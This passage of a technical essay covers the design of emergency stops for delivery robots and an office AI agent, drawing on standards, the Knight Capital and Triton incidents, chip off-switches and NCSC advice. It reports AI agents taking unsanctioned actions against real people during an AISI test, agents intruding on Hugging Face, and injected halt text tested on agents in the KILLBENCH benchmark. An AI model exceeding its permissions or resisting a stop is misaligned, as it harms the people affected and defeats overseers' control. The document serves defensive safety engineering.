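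If the fleet certificate on the delivery robots expired without a replacement, the robots could no longer connect to the server that sends new ones. Someone would have to visit each robot and install a new certificate by cable. The closed-yard test would reveal this problem beforehand, even for a certificate the supplier forgot to list.

An expiry that nobody expects is useless as a stop, but a lease, which is an expiry the operator sets on purpose, is a more serious candidate for a kill path.

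### When someone rolls back a running system

SoftBank restored its service in less than four and a half hours by installing an older version of the software on all the switches. This probably worked because the older version did not contain the expired certificate. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) reports the problem in only two versions.

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, also tried a rollback when its trading system went wrong on 1 August 2012, and the rollback increased its losses. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events in detail.

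Knight's order router, SMARS, filled each customer order by sending one or more smaller orders to the exchanges. Its servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to a different part of the code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything started Power Peg, it would send orders without limit.

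In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker attached to an order. The flag had once triggered Power Peg and would now trigger the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The staged release could not have revealed the mistake, because orders for the programme did not arrive until 1 August and the faulty server was the one without the update.

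When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent orders in rapid succession. Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading, and in one attempt to fix the problem they removed the new code from the seven correct servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

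The technicians had put back the old code but had not changed the orders coming in. An older version is safe only if everything it receives still means what it did when that version was in use. The robot fleet could have the same problem. Suppose the new driving software treats "zone 4" in the settings as a school street, where robots must go slowly, and the previous version treats it as a test yard with no speed limit. If the supplier rolls back the driving software without the settings, the robots will pass schools at full speed.

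Knight could have limited its losses by cutting the router's connection to the market, even without understanding the flag. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

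For both the robots and the office agent, it is safer to stop the system first, using a method that works whatever caused the problem, and then roll back. A rollback also works only if the machine can still receive it, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

### Using a lease as the stop

The one advantage of a lease over every other form of stop is that nothing has to reach the system. To halt a robot, the operator lets its lease run out, which works even if the network is down or a thief blocks the robot's signal. The drawbacks, both of which can be calculated, are the delay and the risk that an ordinary network fault will stop a healthy system.

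Let *L* be the length of the lease and *r* the interval between renewals, each of which resets the time remaining to *L*. If renewals stop just after one arrives, the system runs for another *L*. If they stop just before the next one is due, *r* of the lease has already passed, so the system runs for another *L* − *r*. It therefore runs for between *L* − *r* and *L* after renewals stop.

For the false stops, assume that the channel carrying the renewals has 12 outages a year, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 hours. Under this distribution most outages are short, and the probability that one lasts longer than *t* hours is e^(−*t*/2). Assume too that the system renews its lease as soon as the channel returns. An outage then causes a false stop only if it lasts longer than the time remaining on the lease. In the worst case that time is *L* − *r*, which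 gives:

False stops a year = 12 × e^(−(*L* − *r*)/2), with *L* and *r* in hours.

The table applies the formula to three leases. The last column shows the maximum number of tool calls the office agent could make, at five a second, before the lease stopped it.

| Lease and renewal interval | Working | False stops a year | Time to stop | Office agent's calls in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, renewed hourly | 12 × e^(−23/2) = 12 × 0.00001 | about 0.0001 | 23 to 24 hours | 432,000 |
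| 6 hours, renewed every 15 minutes | 12 × e^(−5.75/2) = 12 × 0.056 | about 0.7 | 5 hours 45 minutes to 6 hours | 108,000 |
| 1 hour, renewed every 5 minutes | 12 × e^(−0.917/2) = 12 × 0.632 | about 7.6 | 55 minutes to 1 hour | 18,000 |

(Outages begin at random points between renewals, so the true averages are a little lower, at roughly 0.64 for the six-hour lease and 7.4 for the one-hour lease.)

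With this channel, an operator who accepts at most one false stop a year needs *L* − *r* to be at least 2 × ln 12, or about five hours, which is far too long to wait in an emergency. Even the one-hour lease would have run out too late for Knight, whose router did the damage in 45 minutes.

Shortening the lease further would not help the robot fleet much. If outages affect the whole mobile network, a one-hour lease would halt all 200 robots at once about every seven weeks. If each robot loses its connection independently at the same rate, the operator would have to deal with about 1,500 separate stoppages a year.

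The very low rate of false stops for the 24-hour lease is the least reliable result in the table, because it depends entirely on very long outages, which the exponential distribution makes almost impossible. With 12 outages a year, the formula predicts one of 23 hours or more about once in 8,000 years. O2's outage in 2018 lasted almost that long. Robots on O2's network with a 24-hour lease might have come within 20 minutes of stopping, and with a six-hour lease they would all have stopped by 10:30 that morning. If an outage of a day or more happens even once in ten years, the 24-hour lease causes about 0.1 false stops a year, some 800 times the figure in the table. Operators should replace the assumed figures with their own outage records, and add one or two long outages in case the records cover too short a period to include any.

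A better connection greatly reduces false stops, because their number depends on how long the lease is compared with a typical outage. The office agent's program runs on a rented server, where outages might average five minutes. With 12 outages a year, the one-hour lease would cause only about 0.0002 false stops a year, again leaving out very long outages. The firm could reasonably use a lease that short, particularly if expiry only prevents the agent from starting new tasks. It would still need a faster way to stop the agent, which could make 18,000 calls before the lease expired.

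A lease therefore works best as a backstop that limits how long a system can run after every other control has failed. It suits a copy of the office agent that someone has left running on a forgotten server. It adds less to a delivery robot, whose battery would probably run down within 24 hours anyway unless the robot can recharge itself.

The protection the backstop gives depends on who renews the lease and what checks it. If the supplier's server renews every lease automatically, robots that are driving into people will keep getting renewals until someone tells the server to stop. Anyone who steals the key that signs the renewals can keep issuing them. If the driving software also checks whether the lease has expired, an update that breaks the software may break the check too. Setting the clock back will extend any lease. A lease renewed through the update channel protects the operator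 when that channel stops working, but gives little protection against someone who has taken it over. To protect against a takeover, the operator would have to issue the renewals from its own server, with a key that the supplier does not hold, and have something other than the driving software enforce the expiry.

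## Specifying the stop and choosing where it acts

A lease can leave a faulty system running for most of an hour, so both operators also need a stop that a person can trigger and that works within seconds. A usable requirement for this stop specifies what must cease, how fast, in what order, and what takes over, because "The system shall have an emergency stop" is too vague to build or test.

### What must cease, and what takes over

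An agent has stopped when it can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes this test because an instruction to stop does little while the agent can still use its tools. Both conditions are necessary. If a firm cancels an agent's passwords but leaves the program running, the agent can resume work as soon as someone restores them. If the firm ends the program but leaves the passwords valid, a second copy of the program can use them.

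The requirement should also state how much of the system a command stops. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains behind it, so Perez treats a stop as something drivers and controllers have to coordinate. Halting all 200 delivery robots at once could block pavements across the city. Their operator will probably want separate commands for one robot, one district and the whole fleet.

Specifying the stop also means planning for the work the system was doing. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't bring the plants back. That takes days, and people need water in the meantime. The office agent is easier to replace, with an employee who can open the mailbox and knows which invoices are due that day. Someone has to collect a stopped robot, and its lights should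 stay on so that nobody trips over it in the dark.

### Stop categories for machines

Factory engineers have standard terms for how a machine stops. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. Friction or mechanical brakes then bring the machine to rest.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, and removes it once the machine is standing still.
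- Category 2 also brakes under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

If a robot travelling at 2 metres a second loses motor power and friction alone slows it by 0.3 metres per second squared, it coasts for almost 7 metres. On a slope it may not stop at all. Brakes that are applied by springs and held off by electricity would solve this, since losing power would engage them. Braking with the motors first is gentler, but depends on a motor controller that may be the faulty part. A timer allows the two methods to be combined. The robot first brakes with its motors, and after three seconds the power goes off and the spring brakes engage, whether or not the controller has reported a standstill.

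A robot pausing at a crossing should keep its power on so that it can hold its position on a hill and set off again at once. In an emergency, leaving the power on is unsuitable because a false command could move the wheels while someone is freeing a trapped foot. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, accepts only category 0 or category 1.

A machine may need a gentle stop and an abrupt one. Perez writes that an ordinary "glide stop" on Washington's Metro brought an escalator to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency button stops an escalator immediately, so pressing it needlessly can injure riders.

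The standards don't cover office software, but the same distinction applies there. The firm can immediately end the agent's program and cancel its passwords, let it finish the current payment first, or pause it with its passwords still valid. A pause is convenient for checking a draft email, but during a suspected attack it means a single command could start the agent acting again.

### Priority and reset

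Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop overrides every other function of the machine without disabling other protections, such as those that release trapped people. A robot should therefore obey the stop even while installing an update or following a remote driver's commands. Software can easily break this rule. If the office agent's program handles incoming commands in the order they arrive, a stop command may wait behind forty unanswered emails.

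Resetting the stop must not restart the machine. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately releases it at the same device. The release only permits a restart, which takes a separate command. This protects anyone whose hand is still in the machinery.

To keep a service available, server administrators often install software that restarts a crashed program within seconds. This software may also restart a program that someone stopped on purpose, and an updater that restarts the system after installing a new version creates the same problem. The stop therefore has to set a "stopped" marker that survives a reboot. The restarting software has to check this marker, and the agent's own credentials must not be able to change it.

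### Why some systems must stop in sequence

A chemical reactor can become more dangerous when someone switches it off. Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat. One pump feeds in the liquids, another circulates cooling water, and a motor stirs the mixture. If the operator cuts the power to all three, the liquids already in the vessel keep reacting without cooling. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, and the pressure may burst the vessel. It is safer to stop the feed first, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has died down, release any remaining pressure, and then switch off the rest.

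Engineers work out this order before the plant runs. Perez describes several layers of protection that carry it out. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, separate sensors and logic close the shutdown valves when a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment are there in case the automatic shutdown fails.

Perez applies the idea to AI agents, which leave scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind when they stop. If the office agent's program ends after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment, an employee who sees no record may pay it again. The firm could also cancel the wrong access first. If it closes its entire connection to the bank, nobody can recall the payment the agent scheduled for five o'clock.

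A better sequence is to block the agent's own access to payments and outgoing mail, then end the program and anything it started, and then use an administrator's account to cancel scheduled tasks and reconcile the day's payments. The server should stay on until someone has copied its records.

The choice is harder for the robots. A robot that brakes at once may stop on a tram line, while one that first drives to the edge of the pavement relies on the navigation model and driving software that may have caused the emergency. The operator could provide a "park" command for when the software can still be trusted, such as during a storm warning, and a "stop" command for all other cases. An employee who isn't sure should use "stop", then call the tram company if the robot is on the rails.

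### Two time budgets

A robot's stopping distance has two parts. During the delay *t* between the command and the brakes, the robot continues at its speed *v*. It then slows down at a rate *a*:

Stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 2 metres a second, with a half-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 1 metre while they do. It stops after 2 metres and 1.5 seconds. If wet leaves halve the braking, it needs 3 metres. If a mobile connection lengthens the delay to three seconds, it needs 7 metres on dry ground.

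Even a kill path with no delay could not stop this robot in less than a metre. Perez likewise points out that no rule can shorten the time a train takes to brake, but a speed limit can keep the available braking adequate. For the robot to stop within 1 metre, including the distance it travels during the half-second delay, the formula gives a top speed of about 1.24 metres a second.

The calculation starts when someone gives the command, so it leaves out the time a dispatcher needs to notice a problem and decide. If that takes ten seconds, the robot travels another 20 metres. A remote stop therefore can't prevent most collisions, so the robot needs its own obstacle sensors and brakes. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop likewise supplements other safeguards and can't replace them.

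For the office agent, the equivalent of stopping distance is the number of actions it takes before it stops. If it makes 300 calls a minute and one in twenty sends an email, it will send 15 emails in the 60 seconds before a stop takes effect.

Sixty seconds is optimistic. On 28 July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the test's 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within roughly one hour of discovering it, which doesn't include the time before anyone noticed.

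An automatic monitor can react faster than a person. Perez cites one that detected 94.7% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step is one tool call, the office agent takes 3.7 steps in about three-quarters of a second. That is too short for a person to act on the warning, but a monitor connected directly to the stop could. The firm would have to accept some false alarms, and about one violation in twenty would still go undetected.

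The firm can also arrange the work so that a slow stop is good enough, as the speed limit does for the robot. Suppose the mail server holds each of the agent's emails for two minutes before sending it. A stop at 60 seconds then catches all 15, as long as it also freezes the outbox. The hold has to last longer than the time from the first bad action to the stop. A two-minute delay matters little for ordinary email, and many supplier payments could probably wait a day.

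With these figures, the two operators can write requirements that someone else could test. The robot's limits allow for wet pavement.

| | Delivery robot | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| What must cease | All movement of the wheels | All tool calls, by every copy of the program |
| How fast | Standing still within 3 metres of the command; motor power off after 3 seconds in any case | No service accepts a call more than 10 seconds after the command, which allows at most 50 calls |
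| Order | Brake, remove motor power, report position; lights and radio stay on | Block payments and mail, end the program, cancel scheduled tasks, copy records |
| What takes over | Spring brakes hold the robot; staff collect it within an hour | A named employee takes over the mailbox and the day's invoices |
| Confirmation | A separate sensor shows the wheels still and the motor power off | A check from another account finds no running process, pending task or valid credential |
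| Restart | Someone beside the robot releases the stop, then a dispatcher restarts it | A named administrator clears the marker, then starts the program |

### Comparing the places where a stop can act

The same command can act on the model's inputs, the running program, the credentials, the network, the power supply or the chip. The speeds below for the chip come from a published proposal, and the rest are estimates for the two examples.

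| Place | Speed | Reach | What it leaves running | Needs the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's inputs | When the agent next reads something | Agents that read the message | Everything, if the model disregards it | Yes |
| Running program | Seconds | The copies that someone finds and ends | Other copies, programs it started, scheduled tasks | No |
| Credentials | Seconds, or up to an hour if a service accepts old tokens | Every copy that uses the credential | The program, and any service it reaches another way | No |
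| Network | Seconds | Everything on the far side of the cut | Work on the same machine, including an on-board model | No |
| Power | Immediate at the motor or machine | Everything on that supply | Copies elsewhere; a robot's momentum | No |
| Chip | Possibly days | Every equipped chip that gets no new licence | Ordinary processors, motors and scheduled tasks | No |

### A stop that the agent has to read

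*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* measures how well a stop works when it acts only through a model's inputs. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data. The second page each agent opens contains text intended to make it halt. The paper reports the halt rate, which is how often an agent stops on first reading the text, before any harmful action, excluding runs in which the model had already refused. If the text halts a share *K* of all runs and the model refuses a share *R* before seeing it, the halt rate is *K*/(1 − *R*). With *K* at 40% and *R* at 20%, the rate is 50%.

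The most effective of four kinds of text was one that an automated search had selected from 100 candidates. It halted 47% of runs on average, compared with 46% for a handwritten command, 23% for a legal warning and 4% for a string of characters optimised against a different model. The best text's results varied widely between agents. It halted 98% of runs by an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could read images, but averaged 16% against agents whose system prompt told them to disregard such text.

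It also halted agents that were doing nothing wrong. Agents using GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks on clean pages, 22% on pages with the best text, and under 1% on pages with the handwritten command.

These rates are upper limits in one respect, because the benchmark ensures that the agent receives the text. If only half the agents opened the page, a 47% halt rate would fall to about 24%. Each rate also comes from a single run, so small differences, such as 47% versus 46%, mean little.

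A website owner without access to the agent might still put such text on a payment page, where few legitimate agents should be. The firm that runs the office agent controls its program and passwords, so it has no reason to depend on a method that fails about half the time.

### Ending the program and cutting its connections

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice for organisations that run autonomous agents, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unsanctioned action. Early that month its chief technology officer had warned in an NCSC statement that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to come.

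The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than ending the agent's process. The organisation should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its communication with the model.

Cutting the office agent's connection to the hosted model stops its program from getting new instructions, though the program may work through those it already has. Cutting network access prevents the program from carrying out instructions anywhere except on its own server. The firm should make both cuts, because it may not find every copy of the program in the first minute.

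A delivery robot's model and motors are in the same machine, so neither cut would stop it unless the supplier had programmed it to park when it loses contact.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advises separating the agent's program, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model, where possible. If the program and the model share one server, there is no connection between them to cut. This advice is in tension with the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, which, Turner reports, combines no outside network access with a locally hosted model. Such an agent can do less harm beyond its own network, but stopping it means ending the program, isolating it from the local model or cutting the power.

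If each agent has its own identity, the firm can cancel that identity without locking out its employees. The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, which matters because some services continue to accept an access token until it expires, even after the identity is cancelled. A mailbox token with 50 minutes left would break the ten-second requirement and allow the agent up to 15,000 more calls.

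The NCSC suggests another arrangement that would solve this, in which a proxy (a program that relays requests) adds the password or token to each request, so the agent never holds it. If every tool call has to pass through a proxy that the firm controls, closing the proxy stops them all within seconds, even if the tokens remain valid. This works only if the agent has no other route to the internet and no access to the proxy's settings.

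Prompts come last in this arrangement. The NCSC recommends using them to tell an agent when to stop and ask for approval, but warns against relying on them alone.

### Cutting the power

Cutting power to the motors is the most dependable way to stop the robot, since it works whatever the software is doing. The switch should cut power to as little else as possible. A switch between the battery and the motors leaves the radio on to report the robot's position, while a main switch would also turn off the radio and the lights.

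The firm with the office agent has no power switch, but it can order the cloud company to shut down its rented server. This takes seconds to minutes and requires a working login.

### Off-switches inside AI chips

Someone who steals AI chips can take them to a building where nobody else can reach the program, the network or the power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes making such chips stop by themselves. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that each perform a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or routing data.

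A block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. To get more, it generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, then deducts one unit for every operation it performs. At zero, it stops doing its part of the work. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

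Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100 chip. To run a stolen chip without licences, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a rival design that puts the enforcement in one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

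The signature check uses public keys built permanently into the circuit, so no update can replace them. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), puts the licence check in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. It could reach existing chips much sooner, perhaps within a year if they have the right security features. But suppliers can update firmware, so this version protects less against whoever controls the updates.

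Both designs use a lease, which has the weakness that a system can keep running until the lease expires. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work. The allowance is measured in operations instead of hours, so setting back a clock doesn't extend a licence, but running a chip at a tenth of its normal rate could make the licence last ten times as long.

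Stolen signing keys would defeat the scheme, as with any lease, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign.

No operator can buy this protection yet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technological readiness of restrictions built into hardware as "Low", the grade for methods with no working prototype. They rate controls applied at the data centre "High", because no technical obstacle remains. Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and make, and longer to displace older ones. The proposal also targets unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. It might eventually help a government that had lost track of a shipment, but the office agent's owner needs a stop that works in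 ten seconds.

### A stop by the target at Hugging Face

In all these cases, whoever orders the stop knows which system to stop. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, stopped the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing which system to stop.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire. One person who needed a minute to find and end each attacking agent would have taken nearly 12 hours to stop them all. A company under attack can instead cancel the credentials that the intruders are using, block their connections or isolate the affected machines. Such a stop works on every attacker that uses the same way in, whatever model it runs and whoever owns it.

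However, it protects only one company. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, including the Hugging Face attack.

Hugging Face also relied on AI tools to analyse the evidence, a dependency few operators would think to list. The tools' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), a commentary on the incident by the law firm Allens, reports that the company switched to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. An operator who plans to confirm a stop with a hosted model should test that model beforehand on realistic attack records and have a self-hosted one ready in case it refuses.

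Targets could get help sooner if they could tell whose agent they were dealing with. Turner reports that the NCSC encourages operators to use internet addresses that can be looked up and to add identifying information to what their agents send. The firm with the office agent could have its proxy add a telephone number to every outgoing request, and have someone who can stop the agent answer that number at any hour. Anything the agent sent by another route would lack the number.

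## Separating the kill path from the update channel

A stop can meet its specification when engineers install it and fail a week later because an update changed something it depends on. Chemical plants and refineries have long had a similar problem. Their engineers often change the computers that run the process, but the emergency shutdown system has to keep working as designed.

### Separation in chemical plants

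The international standard IEC 61511 covers emergency shutdown systems in the process industry. It distinguishes the control system, which runs the plant day to day, from the safety system, which shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit. Each needs sensors, a computer that makes decisions, and valves or switches that carry them out.

The first edition, IEC (2003), requires the two systems to be separate, but only as much as the safety system needs to keep working. The requirement doesn't apply if the control system itself meets the standard. The current edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, keeps the limit on how much separation is required, and is still sold (IEC, 2026). Ed Marszal, who works on one of the committees behind the standard, reads the clause aloud in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, and calls this limit "backpedaling".

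Engineers may therefore share parts between the systems if they can show that this does no harm. The 2003 edition requires that, if ordinary functions run on the safety system's hardware, neither a failure in them nor the access needed to reprogram them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The equivalent for an AI system is that permission to update the model must not include the ability to break the kill path.

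The 2003 edition also prohibits the control and safety systems from sharing a device whose failure would both cause an emergency and prevent the shutdown, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, if both systems use the same fuel valve and it sticks open, the control system can't reduce the fuel and the safety system can't shut it off. A delivery robot's wheel sensor could create the same problem. If it reads zero while the wheels are turning, the driving software speeds up, and a kill path that uses the same sensor registers the robot as stationary.

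The clause leaves much to engineers' judgement. The likelihood of common-cause failures must be "sufficiently low" compared with the reliability that the protections need, but engineers may assess it with or without numbers. They must also consider diversity and physical separation, though the clause sets no minimum for either.

As a result, plants that follow the standard can be arranged very differently. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), an industry group's guide, describes four arrangements. In an air-gapped plant, the two systems have separate computers, networks and programming tools, and often separate suppliers. An interfaced plant adds a simple data link. An integrated plant connects both systems to one network, sometimes with a single workstation for programming them. In a common architecture, both run on the same computer. Suppliers can obtain certification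 for all four, so a buyer cannot tell from a certificate how much the systems share. The guide describes air gaps as typical of older plants, integrated systems as increasingly widespread and common architectures as rare.

The stop command in the robot fleet's inventory matches the common architecture, because the driving software both steers the robot and obeys the command.

Separation also saves work. Control systems change far more often than safety systems, and any change to a combined system might affect the shutdown. Marszal thinks combining them generally makes a plant impossible to run, because staff would need approval and paperwork every time they changed a target temperature. The robots' software changes weekly, so a stop inside it would need retesting every week.

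### How one plant's separation lapsed

In 2017, the Triton attackers reached a plant's safety system that should have been out of reach. They moved through the company's office network and the plant's operations network to the safety controllers, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

These controllers have a key switch on the front. Engineers turn it to "program" to change the software, and should turn it back and remove the key afterwards. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security company Dragos that found the switch was in "program" during the attack. The safety system was also connected to the operations network, contrary to best practice. The attackers could therefore reprogram the controllers through access meant for maintenance.

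Bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the process down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. Without the bugs, the plant would probably have kept running as usual. According to a US government analysis cited by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017), a degraded safety system does not make a healthy process misbehave. The danger comes when something else goes wrong with the process. Likewise, the fact that a fleet of robots drives normally is no evidence that its stop still works.

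The manufacturer's advice includes isolated networks, locked cabinets and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in "program". The alarm is cheap and reminds operators if someone forgets to turn the switch back. On a delivery robot, the switch that unlocks the stop for maintenance could also disconnect the motors, so that the robot cannot drive while someone can reprogram its stop.

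### What the two paths can share

Some sharing is harmless. For example, a robot's stop can use the same battery as its motors if a flat battery also stops the robot. But the kill path and the update channel should not share anything whose failure, theft or withdrawal would disable the stop and leave the system running.

| Shared element | How one event could disable the stop alone | How to divide it |
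|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | A thief with the supplier's key installs software that rejects stop commands | The operator creates its own key for stop commands, which no update can replace |
| Administrator accounts | A failed login service or a changed password locks the operator out | An account with its own login that can do nothing except stop the system |
| Code | An update breaks the function that receives the command | A separate program, preferably on a separate operating system |
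| Network | The mobile network fails while the robots drive on with their on-board model | A second network with its own transmitters, and a button on the machine |
| Hardware | The computer that should obey the command freezes while the motors are running | A separate device that can cut the motor power or close the connection |
| Power | A blown fuse turns off the stop receiver but not the motors | A separate supply, or a stop that acts when it loses power |
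| Staff | One engineer makes the same wrong assumption in the update and in the stop | Someone else designs the stop, or at least tests it |
| Supplier | Bankruptcy or a government order shuts down the server that relays stop commands | Another organisation supplies or runs the stop |

Keys for stop commands need different rules from keys for updates. Update metadata should expire, because an old file may conceal a known flaw. But if the certificate behind a stop command expired unnoticed, as an Ericsson certificate did at O2, the robots would reject a genuine order to stop, so it is better for the stop key to have no expiry date. A thief could at worst use it to halt robots that should be moving, which is less dangerous than having robots that nobody can halt. Each restart should need a fresh signature from a different key, because an attacker could otherwise record a restart command and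 resend it, setting a robot moving while someone was repairing it.

A second SIM card does not guarantee an independent connection, because two providers may use the same masts or, like O2 and SoftBank, the same Ericsson software. An operator who wants one has to ask both providers whose masts and central equipment they use.

For office software, the convenient kill path often shares infrastructure with the system it is meant to stop. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent an identity on the cloud platform where it runs and using the platform's existing controls to revoke its access. This costs little and works quickly. If the whole platform fails, its agents stop too, but if only the login page fails, as happened to Cloudflare's customers, the agents keep running and the firm cannot reach the controls.

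Buying from two suppliers gives some protection because different teams will probably make different mistakes. A single supplier has to build in the differences deliberately. The 61508 Association considers using a single supplier workable with independent certification, but warns that the same people may then design, modify and maintain both systems. It prefers separate engineers, documents and test procedures. A firm with one IT administrator can't do that, but it could pay an outsider to write tests for the stop from the written requirement, without looking at the code.

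### Rules for a separate stop

No update may alter the stop mechanism, because the update could contain the fault that makes a stop necessary. This rule has to cover updates to settings, keys and data files as well as software. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that before the July 2024 crash, customers could choose to keep its sensor one or two versions behind. This did not protect them, because the faulty rules arrived separately from the sensor software. Certification had a similar gap. According to CrowdStrike, Microsoft's programme tests each new sensor version with the rule files that are current at the time, so a certificate from February could not cover a file sent in July.

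The surest way to enforce this rule is to give the driving computer no wire that can write to the stop's memory, so that nothing it downloads can change the stop. A software setting that protects the stop is weaker, because a later update might change the setting.

A stop must also take priority over an update in progress. While a robot installs new software, the program that normally receives commands may be off for several minutes. The stop has to work during that time, even if it interrupts the installation and leaves the robot unable to start. Keeping the previous version in spare storage makes such a failure easier to recover from. After a stop, the updater should wait until someone has copied the robot's records, because a new version could overwrite the evidence of what went wrong.

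Once stopped, a system must stay stopped until a person resets it. The 2003 edition of the IEC standard sets the same rule for plants, unless the safety requirements specify otherwise. A cluster manager, which keeps a set number of copies of a program running across a group of servers, can break this rule by replacing the stopped copy. The "stopped" marker prevents this only while the cluster manager checks it, and an update could remove the check. Blocking access to what the program needs is safer. The firm's proxy relays the office agent's requests, so a restarted agent cannot use any of its accounts while the proxy stays closed.

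Operators will have to write their own conditions for a reset, because none of the forty legal and policy instruments on AI that Perez examined fully sets out when operation may resume. Perez found binding requirements for stopping in only seven of them.

Finally, loss of the stop signal should put the system in its safe state wherever that state is tolerable. A simple way to do this inside a robot is to use a relay (an electrically operated switch) that connects the motors to the battery only while it receives a steady pulse from the stop's processor. A cut wire, a blown fuse or a frozen processor ends the pulse, and the motors lose power.

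Some equipment, such as a pump that cools a hot reactor, can't follow this rule. For parts that do not fail to the safe state when they lose power, the 2003 edition requires backup power and automatic detection of both a broken circuit and a loss of power. If such checks reveal a dangerous fault in a protection with no spare, the plant must either go to a safe state or complete the repair within a set time. Until the repair is complete, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the failed protection did. For example, a fleet operator whose stop radio had failed might let the robots continue only with an employee walking beside each one.

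### Repairing a stop that no update may touch

The main objection to this separation is that a stop nobody can patch will keep its software flaws. The manufacturer of the controllers targeted in the Triton attack released a corrected version in June 2018, but in March 2022 the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use. Remote patching would be faster, but it would give the stop its own update channel, with keys, servers and staff for an attacker to target.

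One reply is to make the stop circuit so simple that it should never need a patch. Suppose the relay's logic has two states, running and stopped, and three on/off inputs: the remote stop command, the button on the robot and the reset key. That gives 2 × 2³ = 16 cases, and an engineer can test every one in an afternoon. The circuit can then stay the same for the life of the robot.

The remote command is the difficult part. To keep pranksters from halting the fleet, the receiver has to check a signature, and nobody can test that check against every possible message. If someone finds a flaw in the code or steals the operator's key, a receiver that can't be changed has to be replaced on all 200 robots. The receiver therefore needs some means of repair, even though the relay's logic can be made permanent.

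Technicians can do that repair by hand. If the robots return to a depot to charge, connecting a cable and checking the result might take 15 minutes per robot, or 50 hours for the fleet, which is about three working days for two technicians. An attacker would have to get into the depot or tamper with the technicians' equipment, and a faulty patch would affect only the robots the technicians had already reached. The weak point is the laptop the technicians use to install the patch. The FBI recommends that computers used to program safety systems never connect to any other network, and that staff scan every USB drive before use. Repair by hand also depends on someone doing it, and the old controllers still in use in 2022 suggest that this often doesn't happen.

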